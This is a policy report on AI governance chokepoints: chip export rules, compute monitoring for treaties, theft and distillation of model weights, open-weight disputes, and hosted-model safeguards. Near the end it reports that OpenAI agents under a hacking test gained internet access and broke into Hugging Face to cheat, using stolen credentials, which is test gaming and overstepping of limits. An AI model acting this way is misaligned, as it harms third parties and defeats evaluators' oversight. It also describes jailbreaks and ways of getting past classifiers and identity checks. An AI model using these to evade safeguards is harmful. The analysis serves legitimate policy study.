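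The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which press reports round to 750.

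The rule also closes some obvious ways round it:

- A data centre that starts serving a restricted company after its chips have arrived needs a licence too, so the rule can cover chips that have been running for years.
- Several data centres that share workloads count as one.
- A middleman cannot avoid the rule by renting the chips itself and training a model for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.
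- If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this part but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

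Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance of 1 December, reported by the American broadcaster VOA, the bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would also review these requests case by case.

The bureau has little direct power over a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, but it can threaten to restrict future exports, which should worry any operator that expects to need next year's chips. Chip suppliers and data centres become gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, and the rule usually requires them to act as what he calls bouncers. They must find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, which may be hard if the owners hide behind shell companies, but they don't need to understand the customer's work.

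The bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses videos or products for people, because they do "not pose the same national security threat". A recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is computing.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. Despite its earlier advice, the bureau now says the 2023 rules already banned large-scale renting to Chinese companies. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. The bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing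 the rule, which the law firm takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### What 750 chips can train

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run might use 40% of their full speed. At that rate, 750 H100s would do:

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

At the limit, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take about 386 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. A company that stayed below the limit therefore could not complete the larger run in any useful time, whereas a competitor with 100,000 H100s could do it in a month.

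However, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The fast end of its range is a halving every five months, or more than fivefold a year. After two years, the same capability would need a ninth of the compute if efficiency improved threefold a year, and a thirty-sixth if it improved sixfold.

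| A model that needs this much compute now | Time on 750 H100s now | In two years, at 3 times a year | In two years, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 43 days | 11 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 429 days | 107 days |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown how much a company can do with modest hardware. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 US export rules. The same run would take about five months on 750 H100s. That estimate leaves out the earlier experiments, which also needed chips, so developing the model from scratch on 750 H100s would have taken longer.

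How much this erosion matters depends on the aim of the controls. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, rising efficiency does less damage, because a company with 100,000 chips can use the same methods to train a stronger model. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, away from everyone the government distrusts, a fixed threshold only delays its spread, and the existence of better models would not make that ability less dangerous.

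Legal thresholds on training compute also miss the gains in ability that some models make by using more compute on each answer, without a new training run. The November rule avoids this problem because it counts the processing power a company can use at any time, whether for training or running models.

### Delays at Chinese AI companies

The best evidence that the controls work is a Reuters report from late November, published in The Business Times. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites anonymous sources on two Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI rents the computing power it uses for training, mostly abroad. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six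 months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas access, and one source said chips available in China could not make up the difference.

The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this, so it cannot have caused Z.AI to miss the November date. A source partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast, and companies sometimes exaggerate how much a rule will harm them. But companies are also changing their plans. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

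Moonshot is now looking to rent computing power in Europe. The rule applies there too, but a company could rent fewer than 750 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It could not easily train one large model across them, partly because splitting the training between data centres would make them count as linked. It could still use them for separate jobs such as testing ideas or answering customers' queries.

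Chinese chips may eventually be a better alternative. In May 2025 the US government warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, but that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its processors. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects China to become less vulnerable to such restrictions over time.

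In the same week as the Reuters report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (weights). The company claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, the delay to the bigger model may matter somewhat less than it seems.

### Who computes, and what for

The bureau says the November rule is meant to prevent harmful uses, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". But whether a company needs a licence depends mostly on where it has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents. A Chinese hospital group that wanted 1,000 H100s to study medical scans would need a licence, while an American fraudster could rent the same chips without one.

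Controls on AI chips restrict who has computing power but reveal little about how it is used. Nuclear inspectors cannot see what plutonium is for either, but it has only a few civilian uses, and they can check that it is still there. A chip looks the same after a prohibited computation as it did before, so finding out how it was used requires records from the chip, its owner or its user.

### Checking what chips are doing

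Many researchers have suggested ways to get such records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the proposals and sorted them into 20 mechanisms for monitoring computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits. He rated each one on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. These are some of the monitoring mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What an inspector would learn | Readiness |
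|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Electricity monitoring | That a large computing site exists | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if the customer cooperates |
| Identity checks on customers | Who the customer is and who owns it | Near term |
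| Meters on the chip | How many operations the chip has done | Needs research and development |

Software that classifies workloads comes closest to revealing what a customer is doing. It uses signs such as power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. It also only separates AI training from other computing, whereas a data centre applying the exemption for recommender systems would have to distinguish two kinds of AI.

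Meters on the chip could make a limit on training compute enforceable. In one design, thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a sealed case would monitor everything that went into or out of the chip. This design would be easier to protect from tampering, but it would fail entirely if someone broke into the case. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and users can access them through the chip's firmware.

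Ansari finds that the most useful mechanisms for an international treaty are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If development began at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then other countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case the few firms that now dominate could no longer put meters in everyone's hardware. Ansari based his ratings on published work, not his own tests, and where sources disagreed he chose the more cautious one.

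He also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A country that broke the seals on its chips would at least have to explain itself.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
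2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that a declared run explains each snapshot.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would not need to check many chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 and uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a secret run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that every chip keeps accurate records and that inspectors have a complete list of chips. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme in the 1980s because they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

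If it worked, this scheme could show how large a training run was and whether the developer had followed agreed rules about it, but not what people later did with the model.

### Better monitoring and more secrets

Even a working system of checks might be hard for rival states to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size and let monitors check them. Daley assumes only that each country would want some warning of what the other was doing, not that either would stop developing AI. If one country thought a small lead could become permanent, it would have no reason to sign.

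Monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are, but that information also shows how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem in their study of arms control, and frontier AI has both features that make it severe. For example, the same cluster may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency.

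Technology that lets inspectors stay outside the building doesn't necessarily protect a laboratory's secrets. Even if each report shows only whether the laboratory stayed under the limit, a series of reports could show how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, they could reveal when its next model is due. A state also has to consider what future AI systems might work out from data it hands over today.

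Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying gives monitors less information. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and politicians who dislike the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks reveal more, which makes the first state more fearful. Better monitoring technology can therefore leave less room for an agreement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides agreed instead on a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

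The argument is a reasoned but untested prediction, since no such AI agreement exists. It applies mainly to rival states, because a government that inspects data centres on its own territory can keep what it learns within the country, though companies may still worry about their trade secrets.

Daley suggests three ways to slow the cycle. The first is to design monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what monitors collected and kept. He calls this filterability, and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. The second is to test possible ways of cheating in advance, under agreed conditions and with independent replication, so that opponents cannot treat every imagined trick as proof that the agreement is worthless. The third is for both countries' experts to test monitoring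 systems together before their governments take positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after it has finished and somebody has copied the model, they can no longer prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties have agreed on beforehand.

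## Model weights as a point of control

Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model, but anybody who gets hold of a finished model's weights can skip the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

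Model weights are a computer file, so they are a point of control only while they stay secret. As long as only the developer has the file, everyone else has to use the model on the developer's terms. Anyone else who obtains it can make unlimited copies, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A developer can lose control in three ways: someone steals the file, a competitor trains an imitation on the model's answers, or the developer publishes the weights.

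### Theft

Material accountancy works for plutonium because theft reduces the owner's stock. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so nobody can detect the theft by checking the stock. Developers have to control who can read the file and monitor what leaves their network.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each class.

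| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

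Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 2 a company keeps weights only on servers and tracks the copies. At level 3 the few employees who work with the weights access them through software that hinders copying. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage system.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data relies on the size of the weight file, which can be terabytes. One terabyte can leave over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. At one megabyte a second it would take more than eleven days, and the model could still send about 170 answers of a thousand words each every second. A company that served millions of people would need a higher limit, so it would have less time to notice a leak.

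The levels rest on the judgement of experts, who mostly agreed about what ordinary hackers can do but disagreed much more about the best state agencies. In 2024 RAND warned that, if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets detailed requirements for the fifth level, appeared in May 2026.

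RAND counted one known leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Nobody had to break into the developer's systems in either case, because the developer had already handed over a copy.

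Reported break-ins since then have involved other secrets. A Reuters investigation in The Indian Express describes several:

- In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.
- In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached its main code repository.
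- In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.
- Later that month the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached message channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic account records.

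OpenAI says that its main repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. There is no public evidence that any of these people obtained weights. But RAND points out that most sophisticated intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them, so a count of known cases will understate the threat from states.

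Developers also have mixed incentives to protect their weights. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders since before the launch of ChatGPT, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one source said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. A company has a commercial reason to protect its weights, but it would not bear all the harm if a thief used them to attack other people. This is roughly the case in which Kraakman thought private incentives too weak.

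The methods for training a model are even harder to guard than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on. In this respect they are more like ciphers than plutonium. However, a thief who knows the methods still needs the chips to train a model.

### Distillation

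In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. Many developers legitimately distil their own models to make small, cheap versions. A competitor can also distil someone else's hosted model without permission, by sending it a very large number of questions and training a student on the replies. The student has its own weights, so the competitor needs neither the teacher's weights nor its architecture.

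Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models. It gives counts of exchanges for five of them, totaling about 190 million.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
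| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. They also count all the traffic that Anthropic links to these campaigns, not the examples that ended up in a model's training data. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected.

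Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, and it says the developers gained access through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. At its peak Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one request per account every 100 seconds. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as though they came from its own model, Kimi. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period.

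The developers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Final answers alone do not show how the teacher model reached them. Anthropic adds that, in its own research, a distilled model became more capable in areas such as biology and hacking even when the transcripts contained little about them. If that finding holds, filtering out questions about weapons would not keep a distilled model harmless. The distilled model also does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

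Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, its latest flagship model. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. This does not rule out distillation, since a company could invent a better architecture and also train the model on Claude's answers. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check how it traced the accounts.

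Other sources give Anthropic's accusation some support. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In July a White House official had said that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for distillation, according to a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security. The Business Times reported that an anonymous source familiar with Moonshot had told Reuters the company had been collecting training data from American models. None of this shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

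American developers have since made distillation harder. Anthropic now looks for patterns across networks of accounts, blocks requests that its software recognises as distillation, and can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. Users see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way to extract the full text. A newer model, Fable 5.1, prevents new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing information about distillation in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

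These measures seem to be working, though partly by pushing the developers to other models. Reuters' sources say that they have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. Anthropic saw the same thing on a smaller scale with its Fable model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from it and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. Kraakman's third condition fails in such cases, since the refused customer goes to another gatekeeper.

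Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. A developer that sells a model to everyone unavoidably lets others copy some of the model's ability by training their own models on its answers.

### How far published models lag behind

Many companies publish their weights because this attracts users and lets outside programmers improve the model. Chinese developers in particular have adopted this strategy. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

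The most useful estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones come from CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre. CAISI tests a model, finds an American model with similar overall results, and measures the lag as the time since that American model came out. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, and that in July it judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about six months earlier.

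The lag depends on which tests the evaluator chooses. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of the newest American models, but Moonshot said the model trailed them overall. Both CAISI figures predate the autumn's restrictions on distillation and rented chips, so the lag may have grown since. Still, abilities that first appeared in closed American models have recently reached downloadable ones in well under a year.

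Whether a model's weights are published matters more for governing its use than lag does. The developer of a hosted model can refuse a request or close an account, but it generally cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who have the weights can also remove the developer's built-in safeguards. Whoever downloads the weights is then H, in Christiano's terms.

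### Copying a model and running it

Published weights spread as easily as encryption software did. But any home computer in the 1990s could run a strong cipher, while a large AI model needs much more hardware because a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory while the model runs.

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, so its weights need 13 of these chips. At around $25,000 apiece, the chips would cost more than $300,000, not counting the extra memory needed for each conversation. Developers can shrink the weights to half a byte each, but this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

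| Model | Size at one byte per parameter | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | H100s needed to hold it | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.4, 750 billion | 750 GB | 10 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| One trillion parameters | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 35 | 18 |

Hardware therefore still limits who can run the largest published models at home, but it is a much weaker chokepoint for running models than for training them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, whereas 35 are enough to hold Kimi K3. Users can also rent 35 H100s for about $105 an hour, assuming a price of $3 per chip, which a small company or a criminal gang could afford. The limit of about 750 H100s in the November export rule is enough for 21 copies of the model. The chips do not have to come from Nvidia either.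 Feng reports that Alibaba and Huawei had adapted their own systems to run Kimi K3 by the time Moonshot published it.

Smaller models further narrow the difference between AI and encryption. In August 2025 OpenAI published a model of about 20 billion parameters that runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The company said the model performed about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a hosted model it had released six months earlier. That month Epoch AI estimated that one high-end gaming card could run models as good as the leading models from a year or less before. The lag may be longer in everyday work, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on tests.

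The hardware needed to run the largest models has also become more ordinary. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. Hobbyists used it to run a compressed version of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at very roughly 15 words a second. GLM-5.4, compressed to half a byte per parameter, would take up 375 GB and fit in the same machine. Z.AI claims that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. If so, the memory needed for a given level of performance has fallen by the same factor, but nobody independent seems to have confirmed the claim.

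Somebody with a good gaming computer can run a model about as capable as last year's best, for one user at a time. Running this year's best open-weight model takes a rented cluster or an expensive desktop, and an operation that needs thousands of copies at once, such as a large automated fraud, still needs a data centre. Computing needs never limited the use of encryption even this much. The limit does little to stop someone who needs a few good answers about a weapon, but more to stop someone who needs a great deal of computing.

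### The dispute over open weights

Many American companies began using Chinese open-weight models during 2026, and politicians began to discuss banning them. In a letter dated 24 July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Two days earlier, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent their own letter, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products, as the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts.

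An incident that month illustrated the companies' argument about defenders. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models. Hugging Face tried to investigate using models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run their own model.

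The Hugging Face case shows that a hosted model's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender. It is weaker evidence that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can download the same model. Hugging Face might also have managed with a hosted model if the provider had a quick way to approve trusted investigators. Whether publishing weights favors defenders also depends on the kind of harm. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and send out a fix within days, but no response to a new pathogen is comparably quick.

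On 20 November two committees of the House of Representatives reported on a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. Their 12 recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees studied three American companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and the coding platform Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

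Uren (2026), writing for the national security website Lawfare, attributes much of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models to price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines.

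Uren finds the report vague about security. It warns that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but he thinks the same is true of any AI system. He prefers its proposal for a national programme to build competitive American open-weight models, which would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading closed models for training. He says this would in effect create a legal framework for distillation in the US, and he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it.

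The report is mostly about American dependence on China, which is a different problem from misuse. A rule that keeps Chinese models out of federal offices might protect those offices, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one. The proposed American programme would publish even more capable weights. People worried mainly about dependence could welcome that, but judging the risk of misuse would require knowing what the published models could do.

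### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, another Lawfare article, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The January 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration abandoned, would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights because American export law generally does not restrict public information. A ban on publishing weights would probably also have to survive a free-speech challenge like the ones over encryption code.

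Governments have more power over secret weights than over published ones. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2 in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and no government could have switched that model off afterwards.

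Just Security, a law and policy website, goes further, arguing that China's progress in open-weight AI has exposed the limits of a strategy built on chokepoints. This claim seems too strong for chips, given the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot. It fits published weights better, because the remaining controls, on chips and on data centres that rent them out, affect people who need a lot of computing power.

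China's government may have the most influence over the next open-weight models. In the autumn its ministries proposed export controls on the core technology of advanced models, as Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft criteria include training with 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion or more parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. It is unclear whether the final rules would require Moonshot to get permission before publishing a similar model, and they could not affect copies that people already have. China's commerce ministry said the controls would not cover access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company that stopped publishing its best weights could still sell foreigners access to the model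 on its own machines.

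## Hosted AI models and who decides what they are used for

A company can sell access to its model over a network while keeping the weights private. Customers send requests, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns only the answers. Unless customers have used those answers to train a model of their own, they have nothing that keeps working after the provider closes their account.

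Hosting is a strong chokepoint because every request passes through the provider's computers, where software can read it before the model answers. Unlike the lorry driver on the bridge, a user has to describe at least part of the job they want done. Reading every message was too much work for the message-board operators Zittrain considered, but software can now do it easily, so the main difficulty is judging what a message means.

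### How providers control use

The simplest tool is a usage policy, the terms that customers accept when they open an account. Anthropic's policy rules out some "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A policy alone can't stop customers who are willing to break it, but it gives the provider grounds to close their accounts.

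Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but users can often get round this with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's model Kimi 2.6 to respond as if it were running in a safe test environment. The model then produced dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to CBS News.

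Providers therefore add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that read requests and answers and can block them. A provider can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and can apply stricter classifiers to some customers than to others. This safeguard only works while the provider runs the model, because people who download the weights can leave the classifier out.

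Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, though the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation got past them with false identities and proxy services. They also let a provider give some customers more access than others, for example by answering questions from a hospital's security team that it would refuse from an anonymous account.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use this last method for their strongest models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to give more users access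 with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic likewise sells its Mythos-class model to the public as Fable, with extra safeguards, and to approved institutions as Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic offered an early Mythos model to selected partners for defensive security work. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. In its June 2026 system card for both models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

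Tiered access lets an AI company decide what to allow based partly on who is asking, which is easier to judge than whether a request is dangerous. Driving licences work in much the same way. But governments issue driving licences under published rules and courts can review their decisions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic largely write their own rules about who qualifies.

### How often classifiers get it wrong

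A classifier can refuse an innocent request or let a harmful one through. Anthropic researchers led by Mrinank Sharma measured both errors in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They tested a version of Claude with 10,000 prompts designed to extract forbidden help, mainly with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Adding classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power used by about 24%. A newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

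Even rates this small matter because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them seek help with a weapon. A classifier that stops 95.6% of harmful conversations would catch about 96 of the 100.

| Wrongful refusal rate | Innocent conversations refused each day | Innocent refusals for each harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 380,000 | about 4,000 |
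| 0.05% | 50,000 | about 520 |

A wrongful refusal usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time. A provider might reasonably accept such refusals to guard against weapons that could kill thousands of people, but they would be harder to justify for preventing petty fraud.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each new jailbreak had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice the earlier failures. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed had risen from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart.

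Anthropic's figures come from its own tests and cover a subject that few customers ask about. Hacking is a harder case because defenders ask for much the same things as attackers. The average refusal rate over ordinary traffic can also be low even when the rate is very high for the small group whose work resembles an attack.

### The Hugging Face responders

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face put members of that group in a difficult position. According to OpenAI, its models gained internet access during a hacking test called ExploitGym. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke in to cheat, using stolen credentials and previously unreported flaws.

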